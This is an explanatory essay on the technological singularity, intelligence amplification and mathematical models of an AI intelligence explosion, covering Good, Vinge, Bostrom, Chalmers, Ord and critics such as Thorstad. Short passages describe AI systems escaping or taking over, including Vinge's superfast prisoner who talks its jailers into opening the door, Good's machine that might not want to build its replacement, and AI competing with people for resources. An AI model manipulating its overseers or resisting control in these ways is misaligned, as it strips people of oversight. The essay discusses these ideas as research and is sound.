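# The technological singularity and the prospect of AI augmenting human memory and thinking

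## What is the technological singularity, and how does it differ from augmenting people?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress so fast, and in such strange directions, that nobody can predict what it will bring. In most accounts, engineers build an artificial intelligence that designs machines better than they do, that machine designs a better one, and people soon stop being the source of new technology. Intelligence amplification, by contrast, means using any technology, such as a notebook, a chatbot or a brain implant, to improve people's own ability to remember, understand and solve problems. The two ideas overlap because some writers expect amplified people to bring about the singularity, though others look forward to amplification without expecting a singularity.

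### From an obituary to a forecast

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who did much to found modern computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people live. The trend seemed to lead towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not carry on in its familiar form.

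The entire account is one sentence of reminiscence, with no date and no indication of which man said what. It follows a remark by von Neumann that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policy makers, the computer scientist Amnon Eden nonetheless treats it as von Neumann's forecast and as the standard definition of the term, which is a lot to base on a recollected conversation.

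In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion." Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

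Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to the creation of machines like Good's in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge read von Neumann as meaning only ordinary progress. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, treated superhuman intelligence as essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely accumulate technical riches that they never properly absorbed. The argument draws on evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such experiments even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. Vinge expected such minds to appear between 2005 and 2030.

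### Four routes, three of them with people on board

Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that one may reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
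- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Of the four routes, only the one through computers leaves people out. In the other three, people are part of whatever becomes superhuman, or become superhuman themselves. Vinge's 2008 list has a fifth entry, which the technology site Gizmodo summarised as "Digital Gaia", a network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects that becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. People have no obvious part in that one either.

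Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and thought they might prove easier than building a mind from scratch. He counted every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence, and thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. The example shows that "amplification" is ambiguous, because without the workstation the person would score no higher than before. A brain implant or a drug might raise the person's own ability, while a search engine raises what the person and the tool can do together, and evidence for one kind of gain is not evidence for the other.

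In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most capable people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Most later writers have kept some form of this definition. A superintelligence may run on a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, although they do things that no individual can. Bostrom reasoned that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This makes Vinge's network route harder than it looks, because a world of well-connected people sharing good databases would be very productive but would still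 not qualify unless the network came to work as one mind.

Vinge also separated two grades of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge's example is a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. One day for the jailers would feel like about 2,700 years to the prisoner, who would surely find a way to talk them into opening the door. "Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind, which Vinge admitted is hard to describe. As an illustration, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, even sped up enormously, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of living. Strongly superhuman entities could also exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, so that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

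How much people can predict about a superhuman mind depends on whether it is a faster human-like mind or one that thinks in a qualitatively better way. A fast human-like mind would still want recognisable things and reason in recognisable ways, so people could say something about its likely conduct. Vinge thought that most speculation relied on this weaker picture and that the best guesses about a world after the singularity would come from the stronger one. The case for the stronger picture relies heavily on a comparison with dogs, which could not follow a proof however much time they had. The comparison may not apply to people, who with time and notation regularly follow proofs that they could never have found. There may be ideas that people could never grasp, just as dogs cannot grasp algebra, but the analogy alone does not establish this.

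### What a singularity hypothesis has to contain

The description so far would fit almost any large and rapid change. To argue against the forecast, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, needed a more precise one. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) adopts a scheme from *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), in which anyone proposing such a hypothesis must name a quantity, predict that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will end in a break in human history.

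Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves. Eden mentions quantities that other writers use, including the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, economic growth, and "energy rate density", a measure that the physicist Eric Chaisson applies to galaxies, living things and aeroplanes. General intelligence is much harder to measure than the price of computation, and some philosophers doubt that the concept is coherent. Thorstad sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument. Eden adds that ordinary IQ tests would be meaningless for minds far more intelligent than ours.

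Growth can accelerate in absolute terms, when the amount gained each year rises, or in relative terms, when the percentage gained each year rises. A quantity that doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4, accelerates only in the first, weaker sense, because its percentage growth stays the same. Exponential growth like this can be slow. Thorstad calculates that an intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that even one that doubled every two years would need twenty. For this reason, most writers who model an intelligence explosion assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

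Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, from a starting point a far below X. Machines match people at t = (X − a)/b and then keep improving at the same rate. Observers would probably experience this as a sudden leap, because people are poor at distinguishing levels of ability well below their own and would miss much of the machines' early progress. Under the three-part scheme this is not a singularity, since nothing speeds up, though the people who lived through it might not care about the difference.

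The break in history is the most demanding part of the singularity claim. In Thorstad's version, growth has to continue until artificial agents are firmly in control of humanity's future. Most advocates envisage a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and the philosopher David Chalmers discusses one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. One can accept the rest of the claim without this part. According to Eden, Chaisson agrees that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but sees no reason to think it more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier jumps in complexity.

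### Three meanings that writers run together

People who accept all three parts may still have different events in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, sorted their views into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because new technology helps people develop more technology. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which forecasters can use to estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

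Vinge's event-horizon school holds that humans have been the most intelligent creatures on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because a forecaster would have to be as intelligent as the minds whose actions they were forecasting. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But the example also shows that some prediction is possible, because a weak player who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still confidently predict that it will win.

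The third school, the intelligence explosion, goes back to Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits. The intelligence need not be artificial. Yudkowsky's example is a group of people with brain–computer interfaces, devices that link the brain directly to a machine, who use their new abilities to design the next generation of interfaces.

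Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Anyone who holds that the future after that arrival is unpredictable must object, and so must anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, because faster minds would make progress depart from the old curve. A steady fall in the price of computing is therefore good evidence for accelerating change but very little evidence that a loop of self-improvement exists.

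Sandberg counts nine senses of the term and finds that they fall mainly into the same three groups. One of the others is nearly the reverse of the usual idea and places the singularity at the moment when change is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky had already rejected that usage because he considered it a definition that contains no argument. Another sense is literal infinity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, and critics sometimes dismiss the whole subject because they assume its advocates expect infinite progress. Sandberg found few, if any, who do. When a model does reach infinity, he takes this as a sign that something will change before then and the model will stop applying. Eden instead traces the metaphor to black holes, which have an event horizon that no outside observer can see past.

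### Augmentation without a singularity

Eden's main complaint is that journalists and even specialist magazines use one name for two different scenarios. In one, software becomes superintelligent and may endanger humanity. In the other, people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves, which the writers who describe it usually expect to go well. This contrast between dangerous machines and beneficial amplification is too simple. Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying people was clearly safer, but he concluded that it was not.

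A third position is that people will gain a great deal from AI without a singularity. Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued for this in a 2014 essay in the magazine, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) quotes at length. Kelly expected AI to resemble electricity, a cheap, reliable and rather boring utility from which customers draw as much intelligence as they need, rather than a murderous computer or a "rapture of superintelligence". It would augment people individually, by "deepening our memory, speeding our recognition", and collectively, as a species.

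Improving one person and improving the species are different promises, and they need different evidence. A psychologist can test whether a person remembers more, or recognises things faster, with an AI system than without it. A gain for the species also depends on how many people have the tools, whether one person's improvement reaches others, and whether the skills survive when the tools do more of the work. Kelly's best evidence came from chess. By 2014 there were more than twice as many grandmasters as when Deep Blue first beat Kasparov, and Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human player, had trained with computers. The figures show that human skill can survive superhuman machines. But by Kelly's own account, cheap chess programs had also drawn more people into the game and into more tournaments than ever, and a larger pool of players would produce more grandmasters whether or not the training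 made anyone better.

Kelly and Vinge differ mainly on whether AI will remain a tool. Vinge thought that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kelly thought that AI would stay specialised, with each system very good at one thing and poor at everything else, and that this narrowness, unlike human thinking, made it a good partner for human minds. In a later essay, he called the inevitable rise of superhuman AI a myth without evidence, according to *The AI Cargo Cult*, a notice from the Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded.

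The prediction that AI would remain narrow has not held up. As of December 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. Such models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. No public model yet meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming the best people in practically every field.

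## How would self-improving machines produce an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion would begin once AI systems could do AI research well enough to build successors better than themselves. Whether progress keeps speeding up or gradually stops depends on how much a better researcher speeds up research and how long each round of improvement takes.

### The argument in words

I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than its makers could, setting off a series of ever better machines. The argument predates his 1965 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, traces a first version to 1959. It also includes a 1951 remark by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

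In the 1965 paper, Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations omit this condition. Good (1962) had also noticed that a machine able to build its own replacement might not want to. If the machine were selfish, its makers could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

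Good's argument establishes at most that each machine can build a better one. It leaves open how much better, and a chain of ever smaller improvements would satisfy it. David Chalmers tried to close this gap by setting the argument out as premises that a critic could accept or reject one at a time. The version in Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has three:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
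- If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If there is, there will soon be superintelligence.

"Soon" means within decades. Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building successors, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers offers two reasons to accept the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how engineers reach human-level AI. A more faithful simulation of a brain is only a better copy of that brain, but engineers can improve a learning algorithm and train it for longer, which is roughly how developers of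 language models have gone from each model to the next.

For the third premise, Chalmers imagines a chain in which every machine builds a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed ratio. If the ratio is 1.1, then 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if, for example, a 10 percent gain in one generation led to a gain of only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 percent, however many generations followed.

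Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he finds the thesis plausible. He argues that small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design, since Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing important. This is weak evidence that machines could keep designing better machines for dozens of generations. Turing worked before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, and an equally gifted designer today would find many of the easiest discoveries already made.

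Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence, which some philosophers doubt is a coherent concept. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself. Programming is a good candidate, because better programmers can write better programming systems. Gains in this ability must also lead to gains in others. An explosion in programming skill would matter much less if scientific or social problem-solving didn't improve too, and Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly these abilities are linked.

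### The growth equation

The argument becomes easier to test as an equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends on how high it already is:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly present capability, A, affects further progress. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and the percentage rate falls. If p is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, and growth is hyperbolic.

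For example, if A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 per year, all three curves initially grow at the same rate.

| p | Solution | A after two years | Time for A to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.35t)² | 2.9 | 87 years |
| 1 | e^(0.7t) | 4.1 | 9.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.35t)² | 11 | 2.8 years |

In the last row, the denominator reaches zero when t is 1/0.35, or about 2.9 years, and A becomes infinite. After six months, the three curves are at 1.38, 1.42 and 1.47, a difference that rough measurements could easily miss, even though the last curve will become infinite less than two and a half years later.

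Under the equation, progress can slow but never stops. Even with p well below 1, A eventually passes every level, so no value of p reproduces the case in which Chalmers's chain stalls at 21 percent.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists already had a theory of how research effort turns into better technology. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a version in which new ideas become harder to find, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent work adapts it to AI. Jones's central equation is

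dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, reflects that researchers may duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52 percent faster. The exponent β (beta), which is above zero, reflects that ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 24 percent. Growth therefore slows if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones explained past steady growth by noting that the population, and so the number of researchers, had been growing too.

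AI changes this because software can be the researcher. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the amount of research labour is L = C × A. Doubling the efficiency of the software means that the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

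dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this reduces to the simple growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software raises the exponent by λ because it supplies more researchers, and lowers it by β because the easier ideas have been used up. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β.

Researchers usually express the same contest as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Doubling the research workforce speeds up progress, and r is the number of times efficiency can then double before the increasing difficulty of finding ideas brings the percentage growth rate back to where it was. If r is above 1, each doubling of AI labour produces more than one doubling of efficiency, which supplies more than one further doubling of labour. Ord uses r for the exponent called p here, so the symbol can mean different things in different papers.

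Because p = 1 + β(r − 1), r and p pass 1 together, but they otherwise differ. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, then r is 1.5, p is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by about 15 percent with each doubling of A. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but p is only 1.1 and the growth rate rises by about 7 percent per doubling. With k at 0.7, the first curve reaches infinity after about seven years and the second after about fourteen. You can therefore tell from an estimate of r alone whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply.

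Ord notes that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. That makes it conservative in one respect, since real developers could improve intelligence as well as efficiency and would presumably do whichever worked better. But the model starts from AI that can already do the whole job of a human researcher, so it leaves out the period in which people still do part of the work.

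### Bostrom's takeoff

Nick Bostrom had put forward a looser model in his 2014 book on superintelligence. In it, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, also sets out his three speeds of "takeoff" from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

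The crossover is the point in the model after which most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself. In one example, a constant effort from people outside the system would, on its own, double the system's capability every 18 months. At the crossover, the system contributes as much as everyone else, so the total effort has doubled. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. Just under 18 months after the crossover, capability has risen a thousandfold, and at 18 months the curve reaches infinity. If resistance to improvement stayed constant instead of falling, growth powered by the system alone would be only exponential.

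In Jones's terms, the 18-month case assumes that researchers never get in each other's way (λ = 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), so p approaches 2 as the system takes over. Bostrom based the starting rate on the historical pace of Moore's law combined with software advances, and assumed that roughly constant effort had produced it. But Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law has taken increasing amounts of labour and capital. If effort was rising, improvement was getting harder, and the same history supports a later date for reaching infinity, or never reaching it.

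Bostrom had two other reasons to expect low resistance near human level. First, a system with a child's reading ability and a computer's speed could absorb a great library in weeks, and so leap ahead without a better algorithm. This applies only if the system reaches human level before it reads the library, but developers trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could do research. Second, engineers could run many more copies of a working system as soon as they had it. This reason still holds, to the extent that they can get the computers. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he did not rule out a slow one.

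### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth that beats an exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula, which allows only simple powers of A. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises slowly enough that A stays finite at every date. Starting from A = 2, A is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

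Whether another rule takes A to infinity by a finite date depends on the total time A needs to climb every small step. If A grows at speed f(A), each step takes its size divided by f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If that total is finite, A reaches infinity within that time. A slight change in the rule can be enough to produce a finite date, as when A log A is replaced with A(log A)².

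A rule like A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from one another. Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this rule in 2003 because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the possibility would hardly matter if improvement really were continuous, since a little duplicated work or a slight shortage of ideas would push growth out of such a narrow range.

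### The time each generation takes

In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a new model has to be trained or a new chip manufactured before it can contribute anything. The growth equation leaves out this delay and treats a slightly better system as if it started doing slightly better research at once. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term also used in the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

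If each generation of machines takes the same time to build, capability can't reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of generations fit in before it and each adds a finite amount. Under the continuous rule dA/dt = A², capability A reaches infinity in a finite time. If A instead gains A² once per generation, then starting from 1 it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but stays finite.

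Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described in 1985 how each generation of AI could arrive sooner than the last. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AI systems did the research behind each doubling, the first would take two years. The systems would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and then three. If this pattern continued, all the doublings would happen within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, because the AI systems get faster without necessarily getting more intelligent. He argues that a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa, but that the two would work especially well together.

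Ord proves that, in a model where improvement happens in separate generations, capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold. Capability must have no ceiling, and the generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Suppose that each generation doubles capability, and that the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After four generations, at month 22.5, capability has grown 16-fold. The infinitely many remaining generations fit into the next month and a half, so capability is infinite at month 24.

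If no generation can take less than one month, the first four generations take as long as before, but the fifth and every later one take a full month. Capability rises 32-fold by month 24 and about 131,000-fold by month 36. From month 22.5 on, growth is ordinary exponential, with capability doubling every month.

The size of each gain matters much less than one would expect. In the version without a floor, capability would still reach infinity at month 24 if each generation added one unit instead of doubling it. But generation times can shrink towards zero too slowly for this to happen. If generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time grows without limit, so capability cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however much progress each generation makes.

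In practice, there is probably a limit to how short each round of improvement can get. Ord gives examples of feedback loops that take decades, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, and others that take months, such as improving the main training run of a new model. A system can redesign its own "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it a good researcher and would probably soon stop helping. Ord therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Growth would start at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve, speed up as automation shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

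Accelerating growth does not show that a curve will reach infinity. Suppose that some measure of AI capability, A, grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern went on, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Someone who knew only the equation with a power of A might mistake this for the start of a curve to infinity. No stretch of data can show whether a curve will reach infinity, because that depends on its whole future course. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

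Whether growth is infinite or merely very fast matters little for safety. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

### What the curve measures

All of these models need a number for A, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. For example, chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess strength, have risen in roughly a straight line over time. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, based on the odds that one player beats another, and the programs have improved exponentially by that measure. Chalmers concedes that rescaling intelligence in this way would probably make his argument fail, so he restricts the argument to scales that match our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

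Ord finds that whether a measure reaches infinity depends less on the choice of scale than whether it accelerates. If A goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, so the choice between those two scales doesn't matter. It does matter when one measure can go to infinity and another has a maximum. If A is the average time that a system works before making a mistake, A becomes infinite on the day the system stops making mistakes. Its success rate reaches 100 percent that same day, which is impressive but not mysterious.

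METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people. This length, called a system's time horizon, is a widely used measure of AI progress. According to Ord, a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or at kinds of tasks that the tests leave out.

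The same doubt applies to efficiency, the A in the economists' model. Unlimited efficiency would solve many problems, but much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In fields where computers can't check answers, even an endless supply of AI labour might not produce better systems.

### Software, chips and the economy

The derivation of p held computing power fixed, so it describes a software-only loop, in which AI systems improve the training methods and programs that run on existing machines. This loop is the fastest because it needs no new factories. It also has the fewest ways to compensate as new ideas get harder to find, because better software has to supply all the extra labour.

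Adding chips to the loop raises the exponent. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8. Software alone gives p = 0.8, and growth slows. If AI systems also design better chips, so that each doubling of A brings 41 percent more computing power, then C is proportional to the square root of A. The extra labour adds half of λ to the exponent, so p becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates. However, each generation takes longer because engineers have to manufacture and install the new chips. The chip loop may therefore be more explosive than the software loop in theory and still be slower for years.

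The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also distinguishes two ways of getting more computing power. In an "inward" explosion, AI systems turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, until they reach the best computer that physics allows. In an "outward" explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers of the same quality. Hutter thought that people could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, without understanding it, whereas in an outward one the AI systems would soon compete with them for resources. The industry already does both, by designing better chips and building more data centres.

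The widest loop includes the whole economy. Machines would do the research, run the factories and mines, and build the power stations, and their output would pay for more machines, which would produce still more output. No stage would depend on human labour, but the speed of construction would limit how fast the loop could run.

Hutter reports an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that such a change would have precedents. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, about every 900 years in the agricultural era, and about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson expects that superhuman machines could cut the doubling time to a month or possibly a week. The two earlier jumps made growth about 280 times and 60 times faster. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, so weekly doublings would need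 a bigger jump than either. Two past jumps are a weak basis for predicting a third, and they give no indication of when one would come.

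## Could diminishing returns or shortages stop an intelligence explosion?

Diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion if good ideas ran out faster than AI could add researchers to look for them. A shortage of computing power or data could also stop one, as could a part of the research that AI can't do. Most published estimates put the returns to research slightly above the level at which progress would accelerate, but they are very uncertain, and the evidence on whether computing power would limit progress is mixed.

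### Thorstad's case

David Thorstad begins by arguing that the singularity hypothesis makes an extraordinary prediction about growth, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence. He thinks showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough.

The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so sustaining Moore's law took much more labour and capital. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Thorstad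 allows one partial exception, which is that some of the decline in human research productivity comes from the growing amount each researcher has to learn first, and machines are good at absorbing large amounts of knowledge.

Growth can also hit bottlenecks and physical limits. A program can't run faster than its slowest step allows, and better hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations that engineers can't quickly speed up a thousandfold. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes the chips harder to cool.

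Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every field, exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance.

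This last argument is weaker than it looks. Steady gains in chess ratings correspond to exponential gains in the odds of winning. The argument also concerns how intelligent one machine becomes, whereas the economists' models depend on how many machines there are. A 33-million-fold increase in hardware would let a company run far more copies of the same program even if no copy were more intelligent, though the extra copies might not help.

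### Harder ideas against more researchers

Falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out acceleration, because it is already built into models of an intelligence explosion. Acceleration depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, which is an r of about 5. This overstates the returns for a feedback loop that supplies only extra labour, because chip companies were also buying more equipment. But the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

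For AI itself, the figures are much closer to 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90 percent interval extends well below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones, including two of Ho and Whitfill's:

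| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (another study) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

In the new estimate, efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold, so efficiency has doubled only slightly more often than the workforce has. Tadepalli gives most weight to the computing power a trained model needs to do a task, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Most earlier estimates instead measure the computing power needed for training.

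All these figures come from years in which companies were also buying far more computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent software gains may have depended on the extra hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale. If hardware stopped growing, r would then be lower than the historical record suggests. However, most estimates also leave out some software progress, which makes them too low. They omit, for example, improvements that developers make after the main training run and better ways of connecting models to tools.

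### What a tenfold speed-up assumes

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at its estimated level after AI took over all AI research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40, which measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β = 1.01, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as they assume, nine doublings take about 17 months, and growth is then slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start.

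Several of these inputs are open to question. In the standard theory λ can't exceed 1, and at 1.40, doubling the staff would more than double the speed of discovery. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The starting pace matters even more. Tadepalli's combined estimate implies that efficiency doubles about every nine months, and starting from that pace doubles either figure. With both changes, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly four years.

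The calculation may also be too cautious, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers of one leading company could do the work of at least two million top human researchers, if AI systems of that quality need no more computing power to run than current ones. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. An increase of that size might speed up research immediately, before any feedback began.

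The argument depends most on the assumption that r will hold steady. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Their position is close to Thorstad's view that growth measured at one moment is weak evidence of growth over many rounds of improvement. A few years of data can support a forecast of a few more doublings much better than a forecast of dozens.

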